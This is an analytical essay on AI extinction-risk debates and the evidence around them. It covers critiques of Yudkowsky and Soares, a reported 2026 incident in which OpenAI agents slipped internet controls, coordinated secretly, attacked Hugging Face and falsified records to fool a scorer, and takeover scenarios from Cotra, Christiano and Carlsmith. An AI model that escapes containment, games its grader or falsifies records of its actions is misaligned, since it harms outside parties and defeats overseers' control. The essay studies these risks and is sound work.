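Barnett and colleagues asked why anyone should expect so sharp a division. They gave Microsoft as an example of something in between, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. They also pointed out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them.

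Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated part of this in the book's supplement. They wrote that if people tried to enslave dragons, it wouldn't matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the adult dragons would join together and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues objected that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

Both sides are partly right. There must be a first occasion on which an AI could take over, and nobody can rehearse it, however gradually AI improves. But engineers might by then have years of experience with slightly weaker systems. How much that experience would help depends on whether the weaker systems reveal the faults that would be fatal in stronger ones. S.K. doubts they would, because leading models can probably already tell when someone is testing them, and an AI that knows it can't yet take over has little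 reason to try. The earlier dispute about the treacherous turn was over the same question. Barnett and colleagues' critique was mostly about motives, but it also revived Garfinkel's objection about sudden jumps.

### Whether good behaviour counts as evidence

As their essay's title suggests, Barnett and colleagues argue that no observation could count against the book. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations the training never covered, and Barnett and colleagues wrote that "we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, since its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning would make a coworker's home-made cookies suspicious. Someone might bring cookies to the office for many reasons, including to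 poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a poisoning plan without specific evidence.

An example helps show where the disagreement lies. If someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI has dangerous hidden motives, and then sees it behave well for a year, how much they should lower that estimate depends on how likely an AI with such motives was to reveal them during that year.

| Chance that a dangerous AI would have given itself away | Probability that the AI is dangerous, after a year of good behaviour |
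|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 percent | 9.9 percent |

Barnett and colleagues assume something like the first row, and Yudkowsky and Soares something like the last. The cookie example is persuasive largely because we know from long experience that colleagues almost never poison each other, so the starting probability is tiny. We have no comparable experience with superintelligent AI.

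If good behaviour is such weak evidence, though, the high starting probability must rest on something else, which in the book is largely theory and comparisons. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a claim-by-claim reply to the essay, accepts that predictions about superintelligence are credible only if they follow from a theory with evidence behind it. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends purely logical arguments, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. Such an argument can show that a danger is possible, but the book's title makes a much stronger claim.

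Barnett and colleagues also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models and then called each new result compatible with what they had always thought. Yudkowsky had responded similarly to Barnett's 2023 essay, saying that he never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human approval. That may well be accurate, but a theory gains little support from results that are merely compatible with it.

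### El Louadi's missing links

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), the other critique, is by El Louadi, a professor at the University of Tunis. He criticised the book together with AI 2027, a scenario published earlier that year in which AI systems take over AI research. He thought both repeated a chain of reasoning from Good and Bostrom, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and superintelligence leads to lethal misalignment. He concluded that nobody had observed any of these in sixty years.

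He devoted the most space to the intelligence explosion. He said that no AI had ever kept improving itself without help, and that human researchers had come up with every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. He added that progress had become more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

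The exam figures are weak evidence because scores can't exceed 100 percent, so a model that already gets 90 percent can't gain another 16 points. El Louadi's graph of smooth progress has a more serious problem, which is that it plots calculated improvement, not measured results. He applied a standard formula to the growth in computing power to calculate how much models should have improved. The formula produces a smooth line from smooth inputs, so the graph would have looked much the same if AI had started to speed up its own development.

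The sixty years are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Good's argument was about a machine that could design machines better than people can, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do any AI research. El Louadi acknowledged that the record up to 2025 doesn't rule out later acceleration. Naam and several economists examined newer measurements in 2026.

On misalignment, El Louadi argued that a chatbot that flatters its users is too deferential to people, which would be surprising in a system seeking power. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited flattery as a sign of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues had described it as a human failing. Flattery is consistent with all three descriptions, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

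El Louadi also objected on political grounds. Following Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, he argued that talk of extinction distracts from job losses, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Those harms deserve attention whether or not the extinction argument is sound, so the objection doesn't identify a false premise in that argument.

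### One book, two weak points

Both critiques said the book lacks evidence, but they wanted evidence of different things. Barnett and colleagues asked for evidence that training produces alien motives and never mentioned the intelligence explosion. El Louadi began with the intelligence explosion and treated misalignment more briefly. Because they were criticizing the same book, this difference suggests that the text did not determine which point critics saw as weak.

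Barnett's earlier criticism is also evidence that the text a critic is answering does not decide which premise the critic attacks. In 2023 he was answering Yudkowsky's older writings instead of the book, and he attacked much the same premise about goals, although Yudkowsky is an author of both texts.

The way each critic reconstructed the book's argument explains more of the difference. El Louadi read the book next to AI 2027, in which automated AI research is central, and described it as containing the same chain stated with more certainty, which made self-improvement look like the foundation of both. Barnett and colleagues quoted the book at length and took their version of the argument from its chapter on motives. The critics' backgrounds may also have mattered, since Barnett and colleagues had founded an AI company and were unlikely to object, as El Louadi did, that AI companies have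 too much power. Two critiques aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Both critiques appeared within about three months of the book, much as Belrose and Pope had responded to Carlsmith's report within four months. A prominent new text seems to prompt criticism even when it doesn't determine its content.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Eight months later, an incident at OpenAI tested some of these claims. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

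OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents, which are separate runs of a model, each working on its own task. The agents should have been isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

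Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers to their test, although early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, had assumed that the AI was trying to steal them. But the agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, and for many of them that method could not work because their task was faulty. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

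This finding warrants some caution. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The evidence about motive comes largely from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may leave out some of what influenced their behaviour.

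### What the agents wanted

Barnett and colleagues' sentence about AIs plotting to kill everyone is still true after this incident. The investigators reported no sign that any agent wanted to hurt people. Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, they were trying to fool the scorer. Barnett and colleagues had also named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* presents its lessons for alignment partly under that heading.

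But they had used the sentence as evidence that AIs have acceptable motives, and the incident weakens that inference. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, so misunderstanding the rules can't explain what they did. Advocates had long said that an AI could know what people want without caring about it, and this is a real case of something similar. The incident also makes El Louadi's list of missing links look dated. He had written that AI showed no autonomous agency, but hundreds of agents had now divided up work, assigned each other tasks and kept a project going for days.

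Some commentators denied that the agents had motives at all. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a reader who thought the only intent came from the prompt. Its author, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that developers train these models to achieve objectives and that the models are going to ever greater lengths to do so. The agents' behaviour consistently worked towards a result nobody had asked for, which is enough for judging the danger, whether or not they wanted that result in the way a person would.

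The incident doesn't settle whether such motives are human or alien. Cotra, one of the investigators, described some very human behaviour in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Agents pressed each other to make sacrifices for the group, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, though a few of these may have had little to lose because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway. But *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* describes the agents in the same report as having an "inhumanly narrow" view of the world and seeming certain that only their score mattered. Neither account describes anything like a wish to rule the world.

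Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote AI 2027, argued that misalignment was always going to look like this. AI 2027 had predicted that training AIs to complete long tasks would give them goals based on succeeding at tasks, which they would pursue in unintended ways. Because the scenario came out in 2025, this is the kind of advance prediction Barnett and colleagues had asked Yudkowsky and Soares for. But it is a prediction about cheating, which someone who thinks AIs are flawed but controllable would also expect. Astral Codex Ten itself repeats a distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as here, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

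Cotra was more alarmed. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though this is only an impression, since no scale exists for measuring that distance. She imagined agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruiting later models and gradually gaining control of the company's research. She admitted that the July agents had not tried very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. They also lacked the motive to hold on to power that a full takeover would involve.

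### Patches and crash tests

The incident is also evidence about whether people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. It was a serious failure that killed nobody, and OpenAI responded by changing its training. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* reports that the company planned to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and to grade how they complete a task as well as whether they do. Nicholas Decker, whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, expects alignment to work like aviation safety, where engineers fix one cause of crashes after another without a grand theory.

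That method requires people to notice the crashes. OpenAI took days to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and according to Greenblatt, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, thinks both views can be true. Developers may well patch each new form of cheating, but cheating on tests is also how a less controllable successor would go undetected.

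In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported that the economist Tyler Cowen took the limited damage as a sign that the danger is milder than people feared. Alexander compared this to feeling the first light rain of a hurricane and concluding that hurricanes are mild. His comparison assumes the disputed point, that worse is coming, but he is right that the harm done by one early case is weak evidence about later ones. He also reported that Yudkowsky tends to respond to such events by saying, more or less, that he has imagined them so often that they no longer affect him. That response is consistent with having predicted them, but also with the complaint that nothing changes his mind.

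In *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, published in September, the writer Richard Hanania (2026) argued for optimism. He considered most of the alarming AI incidents roughly analogous to crash tests of cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking, where damage to the dummies wouldn't show that cars are inherently unsafe. He also argued that the risks of new technologies usually show up quickly, as they did with cars, aeroplanes and railways.

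The comparison is fair in that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for a hacking test, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a released product would do the same. But the incident was more like a test car crashing through the wall of the test site and hitting a stranger's house, because OpenAI had kept controls in place to keep the models off the internet, and those controls failed.

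A test with fewer safeguards may even be more useful for settling the dispute about motives than one with all of them. Safeguards that block an action can hide the fact that a model would otherwise take it, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about what an AI would do once nobody can block it. But some safeguards, such as a learned habit of refusing to hack, come from training. If OpenAI had weakened those, it was testing a model with somewhat different dispositions from the ones it sells.

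## Naam and the economists, 2026: measuring the self-improvement loop

El Louadi complained in 2025 that nobody had ever observed an AI improving itself. Within a year, AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research AI did. In September 2026, Naam used some of those figures to attack the same premise he had attacked in 2014. His essay appeared on the blog of the economist Noah Smith, who persuaded him to write it after a long private debate.

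Claims by people in the AI industry had drawn new attention to the old premise that AI could improve itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's view that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". A year earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had written of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

Naam concludes, much as he did in 2014, that each improvement to AI makes the next one harder to find, so self-improvement will speed up progress without causing a runaway acceleration. In 2014 he supported this by comparing AI design to simulating molecules and to Intel's work on chips, and in 2026 he could cite AI companies' own records.

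He also grants much more than he used to. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, and thinks it already far outdoes people in fields such as chess and formal mathematics, where a computer can generate endless practice problems and check every answer. But he doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

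### Fifteen minutes or eleven hours

OpenAI had reported how often its models completed real research tasks inside the company, grouped by how long each task would take a person. On tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. Naam says they could complete tasks that take a person about 15 minutes without help 80 percent of the time.

Fully automated research would require AI to complete many such tasks in a row. If a project consisted of ten tasks, each with an independent 86 percent chance of success, the AI would finish all ten unaided about 22 percent of the time. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better, but research projects often take people weeks or months, far longer than ten short tasks would.

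Naam compared the 15 minutes with AI 2027, which had forecast that by July 2026 the best systems would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 11 hours, 44 times as long. He also compared it with the roughly three hours that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached on METR's coding tasks at the same success rate. Using a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, he estimated that newer OpenAI models would reach between 4 and 11 hours on METR's tasks.

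He acknowledged that this "isn't an apples-to-apples comparison", because OpenAI's researchers work on different tasks from those in METR's test. The definition of success probably explains part of the gap too. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, but if a researcher gives the AI one helpful hint, its success no longer counts as unaided, even if it did nearly all the work.

The 44-fold gap could also close quickly. It is between five and six doublings, so if the 15 minutes doubled every six months, AI would reach 11 hours in under three years. Naam's better evidence is that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. That comparison stays within one company's research, although staff may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved.

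According to Anthropic's figures, its models collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of its research and development tasks, but the company reported no cases in which AI completed one entirely by itself.

### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam's main estimate is that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He later called this a "tentative calibration".

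Economic models of self-improvement usually measure the strength of the loop in doublings. Suppose better software doubles the amount of research AI can do, and the extra research eventually doubles the quality of the software again. The loop then has a strength of 1, and progress can continue at a steady exponential rate without more people or chips. Like the reaction in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor, progress accelerates when the strength is above 1 and fades when it is below 1 unless people keep adding resources.

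If Naam's estimate is on this scale, today's loop has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, one doubling leads to a fifth of a doubling, which leads to a twenty-fifth, and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.25 doublings. At 0.1, the total is 1.11. Self-improvement would add only a little to the progress from people and new hardware.

In the most striking figures Naam draws on, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of words a language model reads and writes) per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take roughly 1,200 times as many tokens.

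That is a very poor return, but it doesn't measure the loop. The loop depends on how much the company learns, and an AI that helps researchers choose better experiments could speed up learning without increasing the number of experiments. Experiments also need chips, which AI can't supply by writing more. The figure may therefore reflect a shortage of chips more than the quality of AI's research. Such a shortage would still slow the loop, as Thorstad argued about bottlenecks in general.

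The corrected range from Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper, 0.82 to 2.42, is far higher, but it comes from linear programming, not AI. The two estimates differ so much that either or both could be badly wrong.

### Millions of copies

A company with a weak self-improvement loop might try to compensate by running more AI researchers at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

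In an October essay, Naam replied that the number of agents measures only the input to research. He reviewed experiments with teams of agents and concluded that a larger team often solves a problem faster but is not much better at solving harder problems. In the clearest evidence on larger teams, each tenfold increase in agents brought a gain no larger than the one before. He wished there were more data and said the estimate would need revising as new results came in.

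Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much higher returns to research. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in 12 months, each doubling takes 50 percent more research than the one before, and each doubling lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

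| Effect of each doubling in the number of AI researchers | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research goes 2.6 times as fast | 12 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Research goes twice as fast | 12 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Research goes 1.4 times as fast | 12 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| Research speeds up by a tenth of its original pace | 12 | 16.4 | 22.5 | 31.2 | 43.4 |

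The top two rows describe an explosion and the bottom two a slowdown. Naam thinks the evidence on teams of agents looks like the bottom row, or worse.

But those experiments measure how well many agents solve hard problems together, and AI research may consist largely of separate problems. Naam notes, much as Kirk-Giannini had argued, that returns can be proportional when jobs are independent. The dispute therefore depends on how far AI research can be divided up, and Naam concedes that this may depend on the structure of machine-learning problems. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't resolve the dispute either, unless someone finds out whether a thousand agents, or ten, would also have succeeded.

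### Rising costs

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied the same question by looking at research spending. According to Smith's summary on Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

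Thorstad had made this argument in 2022 using figures on drugs, crops and computer chips, whereas Garicano and Imas had figures on AI. Higher spending is an imperfect sign that new ideas are getting harder to find, though, because companies competing for the same chips and researchers also drive up chip prices and researchers' pay.

Their finding concerns the invented example's assumption that each doubling takes 50 percent more research. If it took 150 percent more, each doubling would take a quarter longer than the last, even if researchers' output rose in proportion to their number. But in the top two rows growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find, so rising difficulty alone can't rule out an explosion. Smith said the outcome depends on whether the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than AI's ability to find them.

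### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The main evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

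Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI.

The 80 percent is a share of the extra speed, not of the research. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

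METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. The 80 percent figure is much less certain. Brinsa reports that it is a subjective estimate and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. METR also thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher at the company said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

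The doubling is uncertain too. Part of the evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

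Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two reasons METR gave to suspect an overestimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so the improvement on messier work may be smaller. And progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The index also has no natural scale, so "twice as fast" only means twice as many points a year.

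Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

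### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published report gives the overall estimates and a short list of the kinds of data METR examined, including records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, computing power by area, headcount, and spending on AI agents. It omits most of those data, METR's detailed description of them, and METR's analysis of what might slow progress down.

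Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress.

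So the 80 percent is the informed opinion of people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company. That gives it some weight, but nobody can test it the way Naam's readers can test his arithmetic.

### How far METR contradicts Naam

One of Naam's arguments, in Smith's summary, was that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. Epoch AI found that it had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, with progress faster than a straight line from 2023 onwards would predict. But the apparent cause was models trained to reason at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research, so the speed-up doesn't show that the self-improvement loop is strong.

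METR's data, which came out after Naam wrote his September essay, are harder for him to explain. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer, unreleased models make that argument much less plausible. Naam and METR may therefore disagree partly because METR had seen models that he had not.

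The two findings are more compatible than they look, because OpenAI's 15 minutes refers to how long AI can work alone, while METR's doubling refers to how much faster people and AI progress together. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with only early signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time.

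This also explains how AI 2027 could look too fast and too slow in the same autumn. By Naam's measure, reality was far behind the scenario. But thezvi reports that the AI 2027 team read METR's findings as showing AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. One of the team, Eli Lifland, moved his median forecast for an AI able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

That is a large change to base on mostly secret evidence, and a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. The pace could double and then level off if the loop's strength is below 1, or double and go on to become much faster if it is above 1. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the pace keeps rising as AI improves, after allowing for extra people and chips.

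METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but was not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

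### Is AI research as checkable as mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the pace to keep rising. Smith quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently excelled at. In 2023 a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later AI was solving famous open problems. Patel thinks this happened because a computer can check the answers, which lets the AI practise thousands of times. He argues that AI can practise AI research in the same way, because researchers can measure whether a change to a model has improved it.

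He estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI already works at about ten times human speed and needs no nights or weekends off.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing an idea about training may mean training a model, which takes chips and sometimes weeks. An idea that works on a small model may also fail on a large one. Patel's figure of 50 applies to the researcher's speed, not the whole project's. If half the time in a project is spent waiting for such tests, a researcher who does everything else 50 times as fast finishes only about twice as fast. AI could shorten the wait by designing smaller and better tests, as Yudkowsky suggested in his reply to Chollet.

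Some research skills are also hard to practise. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, told Transformer that AI researchers have never written down much of what they know, such as which experiments are worth running or how to manage a huge computer cluster. Collecting examples of such skills would take months or years. Davidson replied in the same article that people learn from far less data than AI does, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible, and companies will pay to find it. Human learning does show that a more efficient way is possible, but not how soon AI will find it.

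Transformer also quotes Patel himself as suspecting that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts" of examples from human experts in every field. These views are consistent if AI research is unusually easy to check. An AI might then automate its own development but still take a long time to become good at other work, including the work needed to overpower people.

### Smith's doubt about the whole debate

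Smith published Naam's essays, but in November he wrote that he was not sure how much the debate mattered. He accepted that an intelligence explosion would be a very big deal. But in three years AI had gone from failing at addition to solving a problem no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counted that as an explosion. At that rate, he expected AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He had written in his introduction to Naam's first essay that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

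He also thought that a possible explosion was a poor reason to slow AI down. If an explosion begins at some level of ability, halving the pace might delay it from 2032 to 2037, but safety research would still fall behind once it started. Slowing down makes more sense if progress is steady, because safety research can then catch up. His conclusion depends on five more years of safety research making little difference to how an explosion goes, and he gave no evidence for that beyond the explosion's expected speed.

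Smith's forecast separates two claims that Bostrom's second premise combines, that AI will rise far past the human level and that it will do so very fast. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence depend at most on the first claim.

The argument depends on rapid progress for two of its claims, that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and that developers would have little chance to learn from earlier failures. If progress is steady, a lead of a few months matters little, so no single AI is likely to gain such an advantage. The danger would have to come from many systems that together leave people with little power, or that cooperate against them. Developers would also see weaker systems fail before stronger ones existed, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

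So the argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but without one it needs another reason to think people will fail to correct AI in time. In Bostrom's fast scenario, the reason was that people would have only days or weeks to react. Steady progress of the kind Smith describes would give them years, enough for many rounds of trial and error if the failures are visible and companies stop to fix them.

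## How advocates restated the argument between 2014 and 2026

Long before Naam returned to the subject in 2026, some advocates had tried to explain how people could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. Others later made the explosion part of the argument again. The dates of these texts show which ones could have influenced critics.

### Adamczewski's study

In May 2019 Tom Adamczewski, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, published a study of how the arguments had changed. He wrote that *Superintelligence* combined a focus on misalignment, the assumption of a sudden jump in capability, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely, and that newer arguments left out at least one of these.

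Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. They argued that even if AI improved gradually, human values would slowly lose their influence over the future unless people solved alignment before using advanced AI throughout the economy. Adamczewski thought they had taken no position on whether this would be bad enough to count as an existential risk, so their conclusion was also weaker than Bostrom's.

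Other writers gave up the focus on misalignment and worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away human values. Adamczewski observed that none of these dangers needs a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but that few would be existential in scale. He also found most of the newer arguments less detailed than Bostrom's, and it wasn't always clear which argument had persuaded people to work on AI safety.

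Christiano and Grace had both doubted the jump in 2014, so it is a little misleading to say that they "dropped" it. The change was that people who had never accepted this premise were now setting out the argument. Adamczewski's study isn't independent of the critics, since he credited Garfinkel with many of its ideas and wrote it in February 2019, the year after Garfinkel's sceptical talk.

In his review of the study, Shah responded to the objection that people could fix a misaligned AI while it was still weak. He said they might see the problem but find it hard to fix, and they might keep using the system because it was aligned well enough to be useful. He expected humanity to cope, but said his confidence came mostly from general faith in people rather than an account of how they would do it.

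### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano described in detail how a gradual catastrophe might happen. He wrote that failure would probably not follow the usual picture of one AI suddenly overpowering everyone else.

In his first story, some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would be good for society. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected society to get better at achieving the measurable goals and lose sight of the others. For example, police forces might reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and investors might own very profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have some influence.

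For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand, and any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Because people really would be getting richer for a time, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

The second story is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce one. He worried that many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. This is a short version of the counting argument Carlsmith examined in 2023. However, training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending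 to.

These systems would make themselves useful at first. Once society depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed together, they would have less reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off the failures. The change could also be quiet. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

This is Bostrom's treacherous turn spread across many systems instead of one. Christiano also answered people who expect to learn from small failures. He argued that if developers are good at fixing those, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would persuade everyone to take expensive precautions.

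Readers complained that the stories had too little concrete detail. The stories also don't establish that people would lose, since people would presumably use AI to catch the systems that seek influence. Christiano pointed out that this AI would come from the same kind of training and might also seek influence, but he could not say how likely that was.

Christiano's argument no longer required rapid progress, but he still thought such progress would increase the danger. He wrote that it would make both problems worse, and that if it were fast enough, they would occur inside a single AI lab, which is closer to the usual picture.

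In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might be unable to reverse a gradual loss of control. He imagined people handing work over to something like 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and AIs that didn't want the change undone would be doing almost everything in the world.

Christiano also estimated less damage than Bostrom's conclusion would suggest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failing to align AI made the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, though he called the figure "kind of a random number". The estimate would fit a 10 percent chance of losing everything or a certain loss of a tenth of the future's value.

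### Carlsmith's six premises

Adamczewski had complained that the newer arguments lacked detail. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith supplied much more detail in a draft report, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He then gave each step of the argument a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true.

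| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80 percent |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40 percent |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent |
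| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

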